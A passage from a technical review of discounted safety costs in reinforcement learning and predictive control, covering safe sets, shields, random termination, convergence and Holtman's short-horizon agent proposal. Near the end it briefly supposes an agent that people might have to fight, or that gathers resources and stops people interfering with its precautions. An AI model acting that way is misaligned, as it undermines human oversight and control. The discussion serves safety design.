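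The rule also solves the pump problem, in which a controller with a two-step window kept postponing a service until the seal burst. If every plan must end with the service under way or with enough time left to start it, the controller can wait until step 95 at the latest.

A safe set must exclude every state from which harm is unavoidable, however late the harm comes. A discounted critic cannot replace the set, because with γ = 0.9 and a cost limit of 0.1, it can accept a state in which a car is already too close to stop in time.

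The main difficulty is finding a large set. Filters built on a backup controller need either a set that is difficult to compute or a prediction window of the right length, as So and colleagues note. If the window is too short, the filter may be short-sighted and unsafe, and other choices reduce performance. The standard way to compute the largest possible set divides the state space into a grid, which becomes impractical at about five state variables.

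Two learning methods can avoid this problem. The first uses the exact V of So and colleagues. The states where V is zero or below form a safe set, because the policy they evaluated stays safe when it starts from any of them. But if a designer stops training while λ is still above zero, the discounting error returns, and the set can include states from which a late crash is certain. The second method is the learned backup policy of Yun and colleagues. Their controller checks each return to the base set by simulation, so as long as the model is correct, a badly trained policy makes the controller more cautious but not less safe.

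In a random environment, safety may not be certain from any state. The strict rule would then reject both test hazards, including the permitted 5% one. A designer can relax the rule by limiting the lowest achievable failure probability at the end of the plan. The shield of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues does something similar with a one-step window, since it cannot give any state an allowance below that state's β.

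### Which error each method removes

The table shows what each method does about the sources of missing harm in the identity derived earlier. "Offset" means that the method keeps the discount but compensates for it with a stricter test.

| Method | Weights inside the window | Factor γ^H | Discounting within the critic | Errors that remain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit of δγ^T | Offset | Offset | Offset | Critic error, which matters more under a tiny limit |
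| Test of each simulated run | Removed | Removed | Offset if the harm is certain, otherwise not | Model and critic error |
| Compensation factor | No window | No window | Removed, if the factor is exact | Errors in the critic and in the factor |
| Undiscounted shield | No window | No window | No discounted critic | Wrong transition probabilities |
| Raising γ to 1 | Removed, if the planner also uses γ = 1 | Removed, if the planner also uses γ = 1 | Removed | Critic error, which may grow |
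| Terminal safe set | Removed | No critic | No critic | Model error, or a set that includes unsafe states |

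## When is discounting safety costs the better choice?

The methods in the previous section treat the discount as an error to correct, but some researchers discount harm on purpose. Their reasons range from unreliable forecasts to wanting short-sighted agents, and some of these reasons justify much milder discounts than others.

### Unreliable forecasts

Hamze and colleagues discount the later costs in their truck's plan because the forecasts behind them are less reliable. The controller assumes that every nearby vehicle will keep its lane and current acceleration, which is less likely to hold further into the future. The discount is meant to keep the truck from overreacting to doubtful predictions.

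Doubt about a forecast should change the estimate of harm, but a discount changes it in only one direction. Suppose a forecast is informative with probability q. Otherwise it is worthless, and harm occurs at some background rate b. If the forecast gives harm a probability of p, the best estimate is

q·p + (1−q)·b

Multiplying the forecast p by a discount weight of q gives only q·p, which is correct if b is zero. Suppose q = 0.6 and b = 0.3 for a street outside a school. When the forecast predicts certain harm, the best estimate is 0.72 and the discounted one is 0.60, so the error is modest. When the forecast predicts no harm, the best estimate is 0.12 and the discounted one is 0. An agent with a limit of 0.1 should reject the action in the second case, but no discount will make it do so, because discounting allows for false alarms but not for missed hazards.

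The truck also has a mechanism that works the other way. The controller requires a gap to the vehicle ahead of

safe distance + z·σ_i

where σ_i is the standard deviation of the predicted position i steps ahead, and z is a multiplier that grows as the designer allows less risk. Since σ_i grows with i, the truck demands more room at later steps, and the discount then reduces the penalty for not having it. The penalty is proportional to the square of the missing distance. With γ = 0.98, the last step of a five-step window has a weight of 0.92, so a margin that makes the missing distance just over 4% larger cancels the discount.

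The margin appears to help with windows of two to five steps. When Hamze and colleagues used a 20-step simulation to estimate costs after the window, the truck collided in 7% to 15% of episodes with perfect observations and no margin, and in 2% to 4% with noisy observations and the margin. Noise should make driving harder, so the margin probably explains the improvement. With a one-step window, however, collisions rose from 32% to 43% of episodes.

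Hamze and colleagues do not report testing the planner with a different γ, so the benefit of the discount itself is unknown. There was also little forecast error to discount. The standard deviation of the error was below 0.15 metres at the end of the longest window, one second ahead, compared with a required gap of 55 metres at the truck's reference speed.

The researchers varied the discount factor γ when they trained the network that estimates later costs. With 0.995, the truck avoided collisions by slowing almost to a standstill. With 0.95 and 0.90, training was unstable, and no saved version of the network passed the final 500-episode test. They kept 0.98. These were informal tuning runs, screened on ten episodes each, and the cost includes penalties for driving too slowly as well as for danger. The results still suggest that a discount factor can be too high for training to produce a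 useful policy.

A better defence of discounting is that the agent will have more information later. A car 200 metres from a crossing that needs only 40 metres to stop has no reason to brake now for a pedestrian who might be there in ten seconds. But waiting is right only because the car can still stop. A discount gives a hazard five seconds away the same weight whether the vehicle needs four seconds to stop or six, while a critic that predicts what the agent will be able to do later can distinguish these cases.

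### A task that may end at any moment

Discounting has an exact justification if the task has a constant chance of ending after each step. Li, Tang and Azizan (2026), in *Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Information Space Reachability*, prove this for agents that train on a family of related tasks so that they can adapt quickly to a new one. They start from the probability that the agent never enters an unsafe state, and define a discounted version with its own safety discount factor γ_h:

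Q = (1−γ_h) × Σ γ_h^t × P(no violation up to and including step t)

Suppose the episode ends after each step with probability 1 − γ_h, whatever the agent does. The probability that step t is the last is then (1−γ_h)γ_h^t, a geometric distribution. Multiplying this by the probability that the agent is still safe at step t, and summing over all t, gives Q, the probability that the agent stays safe until the episode ends. Li and colleagues also prove that Q approaches the probability of staying safe forever as γ_h approaches 1. *λ-Reachability* (2026), a paper on humanoid robots, likewise interprets the discount in a related safety equation as a random end to the episode.

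If a car is certain to enter the strip at step 40 and γ_h = 0.99, Q is 1 − 0.99^40, or 0.33. This is correct if the episode has a one in three chance of ending before the car gets there, and if the ending prevents the collision.

Discounting safety costs suits some tasks that can end at any step. For example, a museum's guide robot may stand still as soon as a visitor dismisses it, which can happen at any moment. A collision that the robot would have caused ten minutes later then doesn't happen. The designer can measure the average length of a visit and set γ_h so that the effective horizon, 1/(1−γ_h), equals the average number of steps in a visit.

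Random termination justifies only mild discounting of safety costs in a task as long as a car journey. At ten steps per second, γ_h = 0.99 implies an average journey of 10 seconds. An average of 20 minutes requires a γ_h of about 0.99992, at which a harm 40 steps away keeps 99.7% of its weight. This discount is too mild to hide a hazard with a short failure delay.

Ending the episode also has to be harmless. If someone switches off the controller when the car is 30 metres from the strip at full speed, the car still rolls into it. That episode would count as safe under Q because the violation comes after the end.

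The interpretation also does not fit episodes of fixed length. If every episode lasts 1,000 steps, a harm at step 900 should count in full and a harm at step 1,100 should not count at all. Assuming instead that episodes have a constant probability of ending at each step, with the same average length, gives these harms weights of 0.41 and 0.33.

Yun and colleagues' safe-arrival value has a similar random deadline, but reaching it counts as a failure, which makes the agent more cautious. Li and colleagues' value treats reaching the end as a success, so an earlier expected end makes the agent less cautious.

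In Li and colleagues' experiments, a simulated running robot had to obey a speed limit while it worked out which way or how fast to run. Their agent had almost no violations across three training runs, while an agent that limited the expected total cost had more. But a robot exceeds a speed limit soon after it accelerates too hard, so these results are weak evidence about distant hazards.

### Updates with more than one answer

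A robot walks back and forth between two safe rooms forever. Its chance of ever failing is 0 in both. Without a discount, the Bellman update sets the estimate for each room equal to the current estimate for the other:

F(left) ← F(right), F(right) ← F(left)

Without discounting, any pair of equal numbers satisfies the equations, as in a similar two-state example in *Sound Value Iteration for Simple Stochastic Games* (2024). If both estimates start at 0.7, they stay there, but if they start at 1 and 0, they swap values every round and never settle. With γ = 0.99, each round also shrinks the values by 1%, so both estimates approach 0 from any starting point.

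The wrong answers come from groups of states in which the agent can stay forever. If a designer can list all the states, there are two ways to avoid these errors without a discount. One is the usual method described earlier, which starts the estimates at zero. The other is to merge each such group into one state, which leaves only one solution, as *On Piecewise Affine Reachability with Bellman Operators* (2025) explains. *Sound Value Iteration* (2018) describes a similar transformation that preserves the highest achievable probability of reaching the target.

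A neural network that learns from camera images has no list of states to merge. Its outputs could start near zero, but training introduces errors. In the two-room example, an error of 0.05 in both rooms would never fade without a discount. *A Minimum Discounted Reward Hamilton-Jacobi Formulation for Computing Reachable Sets* (2018) identifies the same difficulty in methods that, like that of So and colleagues, score a path by its worst moment. According to *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026), this difficulty is why Fisac and colleagues introduced a discount into that kind of safety learning in 2019.

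Undiscounted updates can also converge very slowly. *Value Iteration with Guessing for Markov Chains and Markov Decision Processes* (2025) notes that the number of update rounds needed can grow exponentially with the number of states. Suppose a robot climbs 20 stairs towards an open ledge. Each move takes it up one stair with probability 0.5 and otherwise sends it back to the bottom. If it never stops, it is certain to fall off eventually, but this takes about 2.1 million moves on average. Updates that start from zero need nearly 5 million rounds before the estimated probability of falling from the bottom reaches 0.9.

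With γ = 0.99, the updates settle on a value of 0.00004 within a few thousand rounds. Discounting speeds up the calculation but changes the quantity being calculated. Whether the difference matters depends on how long the robot will climb. For an episode of 1,000 moves, the true probability of a fall is about 0.0005, and 1,000 rounds of undiscounted updates starting from zero calculate it exactly. The problem of several solutions doesn't arise either, because the designer knows that the remaining risk is zero when the episode ends. In principle, the computational argument for discounting therefore applies only to tasks with no fixed end, although a learned critic for a fixed-length task has to take the remaining time as an input.

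Researchers are also looking for updates that converge without changing the solution. *Contract2Reach* (2026) solves the original undiscounted equation one time slice at a time and converges because of how it divides time and space. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) keeps a discount but defines the value so that, according to the paper, it preserves the meaning of the original reachability problem. For the agents in use now, convergence is a good reason to discount during training, and a designer can still raise γ along the way.

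### Limits that no controller could meet

Discounting safety costs can be the better choice when disturbances have no maximum size. If engineers model wind as Gaussian noise, for example, every controller has some chance of a violation at every step. Suppose the lowest achievable chance is 0.1% per step. The probability of at least one violation is then 63% after 1,000 steps. In an endless task, that probability approaches 100% and the expected number of violations is infinite, so no controller can meet a useful limit on either. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the expected discounted number of violations is 0.001/0.01, or 0.1, so a controller can meet a limit of 0.1 or higher.

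Yan, Goulart and Cannon (2018), in *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Discounted Probabilistic Constraints*, use a discount for this reason. Their constraint is

Σ γ^k × P(violation at step k) ≤ e

where the sum runs over an infinite future. They also want the controller to have an acceptable plan at every step. The usual way to ensure this is to make every plan end in a terminal safe set, but a large enough gust can push the system out of any bounded set.

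They let the limit move instead. After each step, the controller takes the rest of its previous plan, corrects it for the gust that has just occurred, and calculates a bound on that plan's discounted violations. This bound becomes the new limit, so the corrected plan always meets it. If ε is the current limit and c is the bound on the current step's violation probability, the expected new limit is at most

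(ε − c)/γ

This is the formula Sootla and colleagues use to track a remaining discounted limit, but here it is an upper bound on an average. Yan and colleagues use it to prove that the controller meets the original constraint, counted from the first step.

The protection fades, as it does for other discounted limits. Yan and colleagues prove that, with a standard choice of settings, the controller's behaviour converges to what it would be without any constraint. They regard this as expected because the discounted constraint does not account for the distant future.

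The numerical example uses γ = 0.9 and a limit of 3.5. The discounted number of violations was about 0.83 over 1,000 simulations, well within the limit. But the limit is very loose. A system with no violations in the first ten steps and one at every step afterwards would also meet it, with a discounted total of 10 × 0.9^10, or about 3.49. The controller's other objectives, not the safety constraint, prevent such behaviour.

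A later paper by the same researchers, *Stochastic MPC with Dynamic Feedback Gain Selection and Discounted Probabilistic Constraints* (Yan, Goulart and Cannon, 2020), reduces unnecessary caution but keeps the discount. Other methods keep such planning problems solvable without discounting. *Recursively Feasible Stochastic Model Predictive Control using Indirect Feedback* (2018) ensures that an acceptable plan exists by using a nominal state, which is predicted without disturbances, and still guarantees that the real system meets its constraints with the required probability. *Recursively Feasible Stochastic Model Predictive Control for Time-Varying Linear Systems* (Knaup and Tsiotras, 2024) reaches a similar guarantee by planning how the spread of possible states will develop.

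When disturbances are unbounded, the designer of an endless task can't keep a strict limit on total harm, but can limit the chance of violation at each step instead of discounting. This limit protects step 10,000 as much as step 10. A discounted limit is better if the early steps matter more, for example because engineers will inspect and reset the system soon afterwards.

### Short-sightedness as a safety feature

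In *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, Holtman (2021) proposes a short planning window to make powerful future AI systems safer. The main risk he considers is that designers specify the goal slightly wrong and the agent then pursues it too well. His short-horizon agent acts indefinitely, but it always plans as if the world will end in N steps.

Holtman gives three reasons for this design. The agent never develops new capabilities that would help it only after more than N steps, so people can more easily foresee where its actions lead. Mistakes in how the reward function values events in the distant future have no immediate effect. And if people ever had to fight the agent, they could exploit its short-sightedness. He reports no experiment to support these arguments.

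All three reasons for a short horizon concern the pursuit of reward. If the same horizon also applies to harm, the agent misses every harm that comes after it, like the planners without a critic described earlier. A designer who wants Holtman's benefits therefore needs a short horizon for reward and a long one for harm.

The mathematics allows different discount factors or horizons for reward and safety. Li and colleagues give each its own discount factor, critic and policy. When the safety critic's value for a proposed action is too low, the safety policy chooses a replacement. In the pump example, a planner could count reward over two steps but check for floods over six, which is enough to prevent the flood.

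Separate horizons also make penalties more effective. The condition that Thomas and colleagues derived for a sufficient penalty C extends to two discount factors, γ_r for reward and γ_c for harm. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the failure delay is H*, the same comparison of best and worst cases gives

C > (1−γ_r^H*)/(1−γ_r) × (1−γ_c)/γ_c^H*

The first factor is the most reward the agent can collect before the harm occurs, and the second converts that reward into a penalty per step. The table shows the required C for a failure delay of 50 steps.

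| | γ_c = 0.9 | γ_c = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| γ_r = 0.9 | 193 | 0.16 |
| γ_r = 0.99 | 766 | 0.65 |

Discounting reward more heavily lowers the required penalty in both columns, because later rewards count for less, but discounting harm more heavily raises the penalty more than a thousandfold. An agent with separate discount factors for reward and harm can reverse its choice as a reward gets closer, since the reward gains weight faster than the harm. The condition accounts for this because it compares reward and harm at the moment of choice.

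An agent that tries to minimise harm over a long period has a long-term goal, even if it pursues reward only for the next few steps. It might gather resources to prevent distant accidents, or stop people from interfering with its precautions. A mistake in the definition of harm would then matter in the distant future, just as a mistake in the reward would if the agent pursued reward that far ahead.

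A long-range safety check that can only reject actions carries less of this risk. The agent might still try to get a rewarding action past the check, but only if the reward comes within the agent's short window. The risk returns when the check rejects an action and another policy has to choose a replacement. In Li and colleagues' design, that policy is trained to maximise long-term safety. A simpler fallback, such as braking to a stop, would need no long-range goal, but it works only where stopping is safe.
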